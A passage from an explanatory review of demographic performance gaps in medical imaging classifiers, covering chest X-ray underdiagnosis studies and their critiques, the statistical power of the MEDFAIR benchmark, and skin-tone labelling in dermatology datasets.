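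The combined data gave the smallest gaps by sex and age, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took to suggest that mixing sources might reduce bias. But the network trained on the combined data had only 8 labels, compared with 14 for the others, so the averages cover different sets of diseases. A subgroup's share of the patients with a disease correlated significantly with its sensitivity in only 6 of 33 subgroups.

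### Why a false positive can be a missed disease

A year later, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) moved from single diseases to the label "No Finding", which an image has if none of its disease labels is positive. They counted "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as negative, so an X-ray whose report only raised the possibility of pneumonia could count as "No Finding".

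For this label, a positive result means that the model considers the patient healthy. A false positive is therefore a patient with disease whom the model classifies as healthy, and the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate. With $Y=1$ for "No Finding", $\hat Y$ for the model's classification and $g$ for the subgroup,

$$\text{underdiagnosis rate}_g = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0,\, g)$$

If 700 of 1,000 patients have a finding and the model classifies 140 of them as "No Finding", the underdiagnosis rate is 20%. A false negative for the "No Finding" label is the opposite error, a healthy patient whom the model classifies as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on underdiagnosis because they were considering triage. If a hospital used such a model to prioritise patients, the missed patients would wait longest, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label would at least see a doctor.

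Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 network already trained on a large set of everyday photographs. They trained it further by ERM on about 80% of each X-ray collection, kept 10% for tuning and tested it on the rest, with no patient in more than one part. The network received only the images, not the patients' sensitive attributes. AUC averaged over all labels was between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the best published results at the time.

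The underdiagnosis study used a single decision threshold for all patients, the one with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity). The researchers chose it using the tuning data, according to the supplement to the preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*. Because precision depends on prevalence, the threshold suited the overall mix of patients rather than any one subgroup.

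### Which patients the model missed

In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. The most underdiagnosed groups by sex and age differed somewhat between collections:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |
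| Age, women only | Under 20 | 20–40 | Under 20 | Under 20 |

The sex difference in CheXpert was slight. ChestX-ray14 is the exception for both sex and age, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues offered several explanations: only 37 of its "No Finding" test images came from patients over 80, the hospital admits only people whose illness it is studying, and the "No Finding" label covers a different list of diseases in this dataset.

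The model often missed disease at even higher rates in patients who belonged to two of the worse-served groups. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates in MIMIC-CXR were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, which suggests that rarity in the training data does not fully explain the gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups of 15 or fewer, but estimates for groups slightly above that limit would still be very rough.

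Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the model was less accurate overall for these patients, in which case both missed disease and false alarms should be more common. They found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, and concluded that the model was selectively underdiagnosing them. This pattern suggests that random error isn't the whole explanation. But a uniform upward shift in a group's "No Finding" scores, like the shift in subgroup B of the previous section, would also produce it.

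Another of their measures reversed the ranking. Among patients the model classified as healthy, a smaller share of women than men were actually ill, and a smaller share of younger people than older people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this to prevalence, since far fewer of the young patients were ill. So although the model was more likely to miss disease in young patients than in older ones, its "No Finding" results were more often correct for the young.

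### The objections

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, argued that the experiment could not show what caused the gap. They distinguished three ways in which subgroups in the data might differ:

- In a population shift, the groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age.
- In a prevalence shift, they differ in how common each disease is.
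- In an annotation shift, doctors have overlooked disease more often in one group, so that similar images have different labels in different groups.

Population and prevalence shifts can raise or lower the false positive rate and sensitivity together, as in the 2021 results, even if the relation between image and disease is the same for everyone. Developers can correct for these shifts by resampling or reweighting the data, or by adjusting thresholds. In CheXpert, 7% of images of white women over 40 had the "No Finding" label, compared with 15% for those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. Because these differences are so large, Bernhardt and colleagues expected a single threshold to produce unequal error rates, especially for young patients.

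Annotation shift is the case that matches the usual meaning of underdiagnosis. Changing the decision threshold can't correct it, so the images have to be relabelled. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that the 2021 test couldn't reliably detect it, because the training and test images were random parts of the same collection and shared any labelling errors. A model that had learned to miss disease in one group might therefore show no gap, while a model that recognised the disease would be scored as wrong. Assuming that the test labels are correct doesn't solve this, because the training labels would then be correct too, and the model couldn't have learned the bias from them.

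This is a strong argument against treating the measured gap as the true one, but it doesn't account for the gap. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of 100 ill patients in a group as healthy, and a model correctly classified all 100 as ill. Measured against the doctors' labels, the model would have 20 false negatives for "No Finding" and no false positives, so the group would appear overdiagnosed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the groups they were worried about. The gap is therefore unlikely to come mainly from testing a correct model against biased labels, though it could come from a model that has partly learned the doctors' bias.

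Label noise was a further concern. CheXpert's creators compared their software's labels with radiologists' readings and found an F1 score of only 0.76 for "No Finding". Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe later work that found enough noise in the ChestX-ray14 labels to impair models. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that this design could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, not that the 2021 models were fair.

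Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised the related issue of confounding in a letter to the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. A confounder is a characteristic that differs between the groups and also affects how often the model makes mistakes. For example, if Black patients in a collection are younger than white patients, and the model misses more disease in young people of every race, a comparison by race will show a gap that is due to age. The 2021 study left out patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, because age confounded their results, but it made no similar adjustment in its comparisons by race.

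### What the original authors answered

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already responded to several of these points in the 2021 article. They held that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is less common in one group, because a missed patient is harmed whatever the statistical reason. This is an ethical position, so evidence about what causes the gap doesn't refute it. The position leaves open what a developer should do about the gap.

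The underdiagnosis study acknowledged that its labels came from clinical records and might already contain doctors' biases, and that nobody had tested the labelling software separately by subgroup. It argued that such biases would make the problem worse, because a model trained on these records could miss the patients doctors had missed, and others too. It also predicted that other algorithms would show the same result, because the cause was probably in the data.

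They were also sceptical of separate thresholds for each group. Such thresholds can easily equalise underdiagnosis rates, but they may produce large differences in false alarms. The clinic also has to know each patient's group. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, and a person may report their race differently over time. Equalising both error rates at once can require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

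### Testing on comparable patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the objection about population and prevalence. They trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, using white, Asian and Black patients, and set each threshold so that the false positive rate over all patients was 20%. They then measured the same models' performance on the original test set and on a resampled one, in which images were drawn at random with replacement so that the race groups were equally large and similar in age and disease prevalence.

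| "No Finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: AUC, original test set | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MIMIC-CXR: false positive rate, original | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| MIMIC-CXR: false positive rate, resampled | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| CheXpert: AUC, original test set | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| CheXpert: false positive rate, original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CheXpert: false positive rate, resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

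Among images with a finding in the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the model missed 25% of those from Black patients and 19% of those from white patients. The confidence interval for Black patients ran from 24% to 26%. That may be too narrow, since 2,500 Black patients contributed 10,782 images, but the six-point gap would still be clear if each patient counted only once. Miss rates differed much less by sex, at 21% for women and 19% for men in MIMIC-CXR and 20% for both in CheXpert.

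Resampling removed the race gap in CheXpert and reduced it from 0.08 to 0.02 in MIMIC-CXR. The false positive rate for "No Finding" depends only on patients who have a finding, so resampling must have changed which of those patients were in the test set, not just the ratio of healthy to ill patients. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, Black patients were on average five years younger than white patients, and 17% of their images showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 27% for white patients. In the 2021 study, effusions were underrepresented among the cases the model missed, while lung lesions were overrepresented. A group with fewer effusions may therefore have more missed disease simply because its diseases are harder to see.

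Resampling barely changed the gap in detecting effusion itself. In CheXpert, the model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap was five points both before and after. False alarms were also less common in Black patients, so this gap too looks largely like a shift in scores, but age and prevalence do not account for it. Ranking also differed slightly on the resampled CheXpert images, with an AUC of 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients.

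Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset. The network trained on CheXpert had false positive rates of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25 for white, Asian and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, almost the same as those of the network trained on MIMIC-CXR. They took this as a sign that the gap comes from the composition of the test set rather than from something a model learned from one hospital's data. But this test can't rule out a bias common to both hospitals, and the labels in both datasets came from the same kind of software.

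Networks can recognise race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap in sensitivity for effusion grew from 0.05 to 0.12, while the AUCs hardly changed. Training the network to represent race more clearly apparently moved the groups' scores apart without making disease harder to detect in any group. But the experiment added only one network per collection, and another training run might give a different figure.

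### Thresholds by type of X-ray

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, looked for a cause of the race gap in how hospitals take the images. A technician can take a chest X-ray from the front, the back or the side, and often uses a portable machine at the bedside for patients too ill to stand. If a model's scores depend on the view, and some views are more common in one race group than another, a single threshold will produce a race gap.

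Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients on bedside images and 30% on standing ones, whatever their race. If 70% of the ill patients in group A and 40% of those in group B have bedside images, the underdiagnosis rates are 16% and 22%. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model misses 20% on both, makes the underdiagnosis rate 20% in both groups. The clinic can do this without knowing anyone's race, which avoids many of the objections to group-specific thresholds. Lotter found that view-specific thresholds reduced the underdiagnosis gap.

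They are unlikely to remove it entirely. In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within the same hospital, view and age band, and the average difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 of 117 models.

### The 2025 replication

In December 2025, Sutariya and Petersen repeated the race comparison on MIMIC-CXR. This is the toolbox demonstration described in the previous section, which found a significant gap in one error rate but not in AUC. They used only frontal images and kept one image per patient, choosing from those with the most disease labels to reduce the risk of label errors. They balanced the test set by including up to 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of the five largest race groups, for a total of 1,757 images. They trained a DenseNet-121 on most of the remaining images and chose the threshold with the highest geometric mean of sensitivity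 and specificity. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so a lower specificity for "No Finding" means more underdiagnosis.

The significant gap was in specificity. The ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against false positive rate at every threshold, were similar for Black and white patients, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each.

The replication gives stronger evidence on specificity than on AUC. Specificity for "No Finding" depends only on images without that label, and each race group had more than 300 of these. AUC also depends on images with the label, and each group had only about 35. If the AUC was about 0.85, the Hanley-McNeil formula implies that one group would have had to differ from the rest by about 0.12 to be significant at the 1% level the toolbox used, even before correction for multiple tests. For specificity, a difference of about 0.065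 would have been enough. The replication therefore confirms the gap in specificity but could have missed a moderate gap in AUC. Glocker and colleagues provide better evidence on AUC because they used much larger test sets. Their AUCs for "No Finding" were within 0.01 of each other across the three race groups.

### Shifted scores or poorer detection

The race gap at a shared threshold is real in these data, since it appears with three rules for choosing the threshold and in one test with a single image per patient. The evidence for a general disadvantage to women is weak, because the difference is small in two collections and reversed in the third. Age makes a larger difference. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the false positive rate for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women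 aged 18 to 40. The finding about Medicaid has less support, because neither Glocker and colleagues nor Sutariya and Petersen tested insurance.

The AUCs are nearly equal, so the race gap for "No Finding" comes mostly from where the threshold falls in each group's scores. These results therefore don't show that the models are generally worse at recognising disease in Black patients. The size of the gap is also close to what prevalence alone would predict. In the MIMIC-CXR test set of Glocker and colleagues, 36% of Black patients' images and 29% of white patients' had the "No Finding" label. Using the normal curves from the previous section, with an AUC of 0.85 in both groups and a false positive rate of 19% for white patients, the rate for Black patients would be about 26% if the scores correctly reflected the difference in prevalence. The measured rate was 25%. A "No Finding" result also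 meant much the same for both groups. By the same figures, about 36% of the Black patients' images that the model classified as "No Finding" showed a finding, compared with 39% for white patients.

The calculation takes the recorded prevalence as correct. If the Black patients who had X-rays at this hospital really were healthier on average, for instance because they were younger, the model's scores are roughly right and what remains is to choose a threshold. If doctors had overlooked more disease in Black patients, some of the difference in prevalence would be label bias and the model would have learned it, but the calculation and the AUCs would come out the same because both depend on those labels. Telling these cases apart would require new labels from radiologists who don't know the patient's race, or records of what illness each patient turned out to have.

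## The MEDFAIR benchmark: ten datasets, six image types and the claim that bias widely exists

The chest X-ray studies all concern one type of image. In 2023, Zong and colleagues presented MEDFAIR at the machine learning conference ICLR, comparing subgroups across six types. They wrote that many people had discussed unequal performance, but nobody had systematically measured it in deep learning across a wide range of image types, diagnostic tasks and sensitive attributes. They based their claim that "bias widely exists" on MEDFAIR's results.

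### The datasets and the training

MEDFAIR combines ten public datasets and turns each into a yes-or-no diagnosis. The sizes below are rounded.

| Dataset | Image type | Images or scans | Task | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 223,000 | "No Finding" | Age, sex, race |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 371,000 | "No Finding" | Age, sex, race |
| HAM10000 | Skin photograph | 10,000 | Malignant lesion | Age, sex |
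| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin photograph | 16,000 | Malignant lesion | Skin type |
| PAPILA | Photograph of the retina | 420 | Glaucoma | Age, sex |
| OCT | Optical coherence tomography (a cross-section of the retina) | 380 | Macular degeneration | Age |
| OL3I | CT | 8,100 | Heart disease | Age, sex |
| COVID-CT-MD | CT | 300 | COVID-19 | Age, sex |
| ADNI, 1.5 tesla | Brain MRI | 550 | Alzheimer's disease | Age, sex |
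| ADNI, 3 tesla | Brain MRI | 110 | Alzheimer's disease | Age, sex |

The first nine datasets give 18 dataset-attribute pairs. The tenth contains brain scans from stronger magnets and is used to test models trained on the 1.5-tesla scans.

Zong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 throughout, a fairly small image network with 18 layers that has a three-dimensional version for scans. They trained it by ERM and by ten methods designed to reduce subgroup gaps or make models more robust. They tried many training settings for each and repeated the runs with three random seeds, training more than 7,000 models in total.

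Using one network makes the methods easier to compare, because a difference between them cannot come from a better architecture, but the results are weaker evidence about the best model a developer could build for each task. A network trained on a few hundred scans may depend heavily on which patients were included. This source of error, the variance part of Chen and colleagues' decomposition, can differ between subgroups, so more data might shrink a gap without a change in training method. *MEDFAIR* also predates the widespread use of large pretrained models in this field. A later benchmark, *FairMedFM* (2024), covers 20 of these models and 17 datasets.

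### The measured gaps

For their main result, Zong and colleagues took the ERM models with the best overall performance and compared the highest and lowest subgroup AUC for each of the 18 pairs. The gap ranged from about 0.001 to 0.25 and was largest between age groups for glaucoma in PAPILA.

Most of the age gaps were large. In CheXpert, the AUC for "No Finding" differed by about 0.10 between the best and worst age groups. Race gaps were below 0.01 in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which agrees with the nearly equal AUCs that Glocker and colleagues found in the same collections. The appendix gives ERM results for sex in ADNI and PAPILA in two places, and they conflict, so they are weak evidence for or against a sex gap in either dataset.

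Zong and colleagues also compared underdiagnosis rates. For "No Finding" this is the false positive rate, as in the 2021 chest X-ray study, and for a label such as "malignant" it is the share of diseased patients the model misses. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was 21% in one race group and 31% in another, although the AUCs differed by less than 0.01. The earlier studies also found gaps in error rates at the decision threshold without a gap in AUC. The MIMIC-CXR underdiagnosis rates seem to come from models that Zong and colleagues selected for worst-group performance, not from the models in the main AUC comparison.

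Prevalence could explain much of that ten-point difference. Suppose "No Finding" was more common in one of these race groups than in the other, by the same margin as between Black and white patients in Glocker and colleagues' test set. If the scores correctly reflected this, an underdiagnosis rate of 21% in one group would correspond to about 28% in the other, again assuming normal curves and an AUC of 0.85. The remaining three points could come from how the groups were formed, the choice of model, or scores that are too high for one group.

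### Why every pair shows a gap

The main figure plots the highest subgroup AUC against the lowest, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Zong and colleagues interpret points off the line as evidence of bias. But chance alone almost always produces some gap, so nearly all the points would lie off the line even if all 18 models performed equally well for every subgroup.

How far a point must be from the line to matter depends on the gap expected by chance. That gap varies greatly between these datasets because their sizes differ so much. MIMIC-CXR, for example, has almost 900 times as many images as PAPILA.

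### Glaucoma by age

PAPILA has the largest gap and one of the smallest test sets. The error rates that Zong and colleagues report for it fit a test set of 42 images, divided at age 60:

| Age group | Eyes with glaucoma | Healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2 | 16 |
| 60 and over | 7 | 17 |

The AUC for the younger group therefore depends on 32 pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye, and each diseased eye appears in half of them. If the model ranks one diseased eye below all the healthy ones instead of above them, the AUC falls by 0.50. Sensitivity is even coarser, with only three possible values, because the model can find none, one or both of the diseased eyes.

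Suppose the true AUC is 0.80 in both age groups. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.20 for the younger group and 0.11 for the older one, so the average gap from chance alone is

$$0.80\sqrt{0.20^2+0.11^2}\approx 0.18$$

With a true AUC of 0.65 in both groups, the average chance gap would be 0.21, and roughly a quarter to a third of such tests would show a gap of 0.25 or more. The normal approximation is crude with two diseased eyes, but a more exact method would still have too little data to be informative. Doubling all four counts would still leave an average chance gap of about 0.13 to 0.15.

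The real uncertainty is probably greater, because PAPILA contains photographs of both eyes of each patient, and two eyes of one person are more alike than eyes of different people. Averaging over three training runs does little to reduce this uncertainty if all three are tested on the same eyes.

The largest gap in the benchmark is therefore compatible with no difference at all or with a very large one, because the 95% confidence interval extends more than 0.40 either side of the measured gap. Cross-validation would give a more precise estimate. Researchers would divide the patients into, say, ten parts and test each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that every image is tested once. If the whole collection has the same composition as the test set, the average gap produced by chance would fall to about 0.06, and a gap of 0.25 would be hard to attribute to chance.

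### Chest X-rays by age and race

Chance is a much weaker explanation for the gap between age groups in CheXpert. The youngest band, ages 0 to 20, has about 270 test images, while the other bands have far more. If a fifth of those 270 images have the "No Finding" label and the true AUC is 0.87, the standard error for this band is about 0.03. With smaller errors in the other bands, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.04 on average.

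The measured gap of about 0.10 is more than twice that. If the youngest band is neither the best nor the worst, the gap is between two much larger groups and is even less likely to be noise. Repeated images of the same patients make the estimate less certain, but the most plausible explanation is a real difference in ranking performance between age groups.

MIMIC-CXR has a similar problem in its 0–20 age band, which has about 280 test images. Scoring such a small band separately can reveal a failure that a broader group would hide, but it also lets about 1% of the images determine the whole gap. Using more bands also increases the gap expected by chance, which is on average about twice as large with five equally large groups as with two groups of that same size. Age gaps based on several bands are therefore not directly comparable with gaps between two sexes.

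A real age gap in AUC can have several causes. The network may have learned too little from young patients, or the illnesses common at one age may be harder to see. Healthy lungs may also look more like diseased ones in old age. The AUC gap alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, and only the first clearly results from how ERM weights the training data.

The race gaps are about as small as those chance alone would produce. One tenth of CheXpert is roughly 22,000 images. If these came from two equally large race groups, with a tenth of each labelled "No Finding", the average gap due to chance would be 0.008. For one tenth of MIMIC-CXR, with a third of the images labelled "No Finding", it would be 0.004. Because these test sets are large, the results make a large difference in ranking performance between the race groups unlikely, though they cannot exclude one for a smaller group that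 was merged into a larger one.

### The other small datasets

Gaps that arise by chance are also large for lung CT, optical coherence tomography and brain MRI, which account for five of the 18 pairs. The table below assumes that one tenth of each dataset is used for testing and that this test set is divided into two equal subgroups, with half the patients in each ill. That even split is close to the best case for datasets of this size.

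| Dataset | Test scans | Average chance gap, AUC 0.85 | Average chance gap, AUC 0.95 | Smallest significant gap, AUC 0.85 | Smallest significant gap, AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT-MD | 30 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| OCT | 38 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ADNI, 1.5 tesla | 55 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Doubling the share of data used for testing would reduce these values by about 30%. Even so, a gap of 0.05 in any of these datasets is not evidence of unequal performance, although it would appear clearly away from the line in the figure.

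The benchmark therefore supports a narrower claim than "bias widely exists". It provides good evidence of an age gap in ranking on CheXpert and of a race gap in missed disease on MIMIC-CXR. It does not establish whether there is a gap in the smallest datasets, which account for much of the variety in image types. Showing that gaps are widespread would require a significance test for each pair, with a correction for testing 18 of them.

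### Choosing which model to keep

ERM does not produce just one model. Developers train with several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the model that does best on validation data, which they set aside for this choice. Zong and colleagues compared three rules for making it:

- Overall selection keeps the model with the best performance over all patients.
- Minimax Pareto selection first discards any model that another one matches or beats in every subgroup and beats in at least one. From the rest, it keeps the model with the highest worst-group AUC.
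- Distance to optimal (DTO) combines the best AUC that any of the models achieves in each subgroup into an ideal point, then keeps the model closest to it.

The rules can select three different models from the same set. Suppose subgroup A is much larger than subgroup B:

| Model | AUC in A | AUC in B | Distance to the ideal point (0.92, 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.022 |
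| 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.070 |

Overall selection would normally choose model 1, because group A supplies most of the patients, and the AUC gap would be 0.16. Minimax Pareto selection chooses model 3, which has the highest worst-group AUC, and the gap would be 0.03. DTO chooses model 2, and the gap would be 0.09. The gap therefore depends on the selection rule, even though all three models were trained by ERM.

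In the benchmark, minimax Pareto selection gave a significantly better worst-group AUC than overall selection, and its overall AUC was not significantly worse. Zong and colleagues conclude that developers can improve results for the worst-served group without changing the training method or necessarily losing much overall performance. This takes little extra work because the models already exist. But the developer needs to know the sensitive attributes of the validation patients, and overall AUC may still have fallen even though the difference was not significant.

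The rule is also sensitive to noise. If a validation set contains only a few diseased patients from one subgroup, the model with the highest worst-group AUC may have scored well on them by chance. The benefit should therefore be more reliable in a large dataset such as CheXpert than in a small one such as PAPILA.

The main ERM gaps were measured on models chosen for their overall performance, which is the usual method. Some of the gap that seems to come from the training objective may therefore come from how the models were chosen.

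### Comparing methods by rank

An AUC improvement of 0.02 may be large for one task and trivial for another, which makes averages across datasets hard to interpret. Zong and colleagues therefore compared ranks. For each pair of a dataset and an attribute, the best of $k$ methods gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank $k$. With $R_j$ for the average rank of method $j$ over $N$ pairs, the Friedman test calculates

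$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If the methods were equally good, their average ranks would differ only by chance and this number would usually be small. A large value shows that at least one method differs from the others, but not which one. The Nemenyi test then compares the methods two at a time. Two of them differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

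$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ increases with the number of methods to allow for the number of comparisons.

For three selection rules and 18 pairs, $q$ is 2.34 at the 5% level and the critical difference is 0.78. If the rules had average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the Friedman statistic would be 9, with a p value of about 0.01. Under the Nemenyi test, the first and third rules would differ significantly from each other, but neither would differ significantly from the second.

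Ranks don't show how large a difference is. A method that raises the worst-group AUC by 0.10 on a few datasets and lowers it by 0.001 on the others would rank poorly, even if most developers would want to use it. Noise also affects the ranks, since results for a few eyes in PAPILA can change which method comes first on that dataset.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 18 pairs come from only nine datasets, with three each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. If the pairs from one dataset always gave the same ranking, the test would in effect have nine results instead of 18, and every critical difference would be about 40% larger.

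None of the ten alternative methods was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUC, AUC gap or overall AUC. Some rebalance the subgroups in training, others try to remove information about the sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation, and others aim to generalise better to new data. Zong and colleagues found significant differences between some methods, but ERM was always in the top group. With 11 methods and 18 pairs, a method would have to rank about 3.6 places above ERM on average for the difference to be significant. The result is good evidence that none of the methods has a large and consistent advantage, but the test could easily miss a modest one.

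The external tests had even less power. Zong and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR to test models trained on CheXpert, and the reverse, and used 3-tesla brain scans to test models trained on 1.5-tesla ones. This gives eight pairs and a critical difference of about 5.3 ranks. A method that came first in all eight would have beaten ERM significantly only if ERM's average rank had been worse than 6.3. ERM ranked better than that, so no method could have beaten it significantly. Still, some methods that ranked above ERM on data from the training source ranked below it on the external data.

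## Skin tone in dermatology and race in pathology

Researchers collected most of the MEDFAIR datasets to diagnose disease, not to compare patient groups. In dermatology and pathology, several research teams have labelled or assembled images specifically to look for a subgroup gap. Some tested models on kinds of patients or diseases that were rare in the training data. A gap found this way shows the risk of using a model outside its training distribution, but not whether ERM would also produce a gap if the training images were diverse.

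### The Fitzpatrick scale

Dermatologists divide skin into six Fitzpatrick types, from type I, which always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, which hardly ever burns. The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, but AI researchers use it as a measure of skin tone. Two people with the same skin tone may burn differently, and six types cannot cover the full range of human skin. Someone labelling a photograph also has to guess the type from colour because, unlike a doctor, they cannot ask the patient how easily they burn.

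Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, compared annotators' guesses of skin type with a dermatologist's labels for 312 photographs. The annotators matched the dermatologist only about a third of the time, and came within one type about 78% of the time. Researchers often merge the six types into three pairs, which removes errors within a pair but not those between neighbouring pairs.

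Labelling errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.70 for light skin and 0.50 for dark skin, and 15% of the cancers in each labelled group belong in the other. The measured sensitivities would then be 0.67 and 0.53, so a gap of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

An alternative is to calculate skin tone from the pixels. The individual typology angle uses the skin's average lightness $L^*$ and yellowness $b^*$:

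$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

The individual typology angle is large for light skin and small or negative for dark skin. Skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 53 degrees, which is Fitzpatrick type I under Groh and colleagues' cut-offs. If a shadow lowers the lightness to 55, the angle falls to 18 degrees and the same skin is classified as type III. The type calculated from the angle was within one type of the human label for 46% to 70% of images, depending on the version of the method. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis, tried the angle and abandoned it because many of the images classified as dark skin were dark from shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

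### Fitzpatrick17k

Groh and colleagues labelled 16,577 photographs from two online dermatology atlases, DermaAmin and Atlas Dermatologico, by Fitzpatrick skin type and published them as Fitzpatrick17k. The dataset has 7,755 images of types I and II but only 2,168 of types V and VI, and 25 of its 114 skin conditions have no example on type VI skin.

They then trained a VGG-16, an older image network already trained on everyday photographs, to name the condition, retraining only its last layers. They showed it rare conditions more often during training but made no adjustment for skin type, so with respect to skin type this was ordinary ERM. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network named the right condition out of 114. Guessing would score about 1%.

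| Training images | Test images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 77% | Remaining 23% | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |
| DermaAmin | Atlas Dermatologico | 40.1 | 27.7 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Atlas Dermatologico | DermaAmin | 6.6 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 14.9 |
| Types I–II only | Types III–VI | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Types III–IV only | The other four | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
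| Types V–VI only | Types I–IV | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |

In the first row, where the network trained on every skin type, the gap is 13 percentage points. If the test set had the same mix of skin types as the whole collection, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points between six groups of these sizes. The differences are therefore probably real, but they don't follow the number of training images, since the network did best on type V, which has about half as many images as type I.

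In the atlas comparisons, accuracy was highest for skin type I on Atlas Dermatologico but lowest for that type on DermaAmin. Skin tone alone can't explain this reversal, but a different mix of conditions in each atlas could. Groh and colleagues found no systematic pattern by skin type in these tests.

When they trained each network on only two skin types, however, it was more accurate on neighbouring types than on distant ones. For example, the network trained on types I and II was more accurate on types III and IV than on types V and VI, by far more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that a model trained on one range of skin tones may work less well on another. But neighbouring skin types may also have a more similar mix of conditions, so some of the effect may come from the diseases rather than skin colour.

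The images also include many near-duplicates, so a random split can put almost the same picture in both the training and the test set. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) kept only 11,394 of the 16,577 images after removing near-duplicates. The atlases' diagnoses are not known to have been confirmed by biopsy, and *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) notes that dermatologists checked only 3% of the images. The dermatologists judged 69% of that sample clearly diagnostic of the stated condition and 3.4% mislabelled.

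### Diverse Dermatology Images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) avoided many of these problems with a much smaller collection in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. The collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), consists of 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020, so a pathologist's report supports every diagnosis. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from the photograph and notes from an in-person visit.

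The collection has 208 images of skin types I–II, 49 of them malignant, and 207 images of types V–VI, 48 of them malignant. For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. Where they found no exact match, they accepted a similar type of diagnosis. The remaining 241 images, of types III–IV, are not matched, so the main comparison excludes them.

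Daneshjou and colleagues tested three existing algorithms. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and DeepDerm and HAM 10000 mostly on images of white patients. HAM 10000 was trained only on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. The researchers kept each algorithm's decision threshold from its original test data, as a clinic buying a finished product would. They also asked three dermatologists to judge the photographs and combined their votes.

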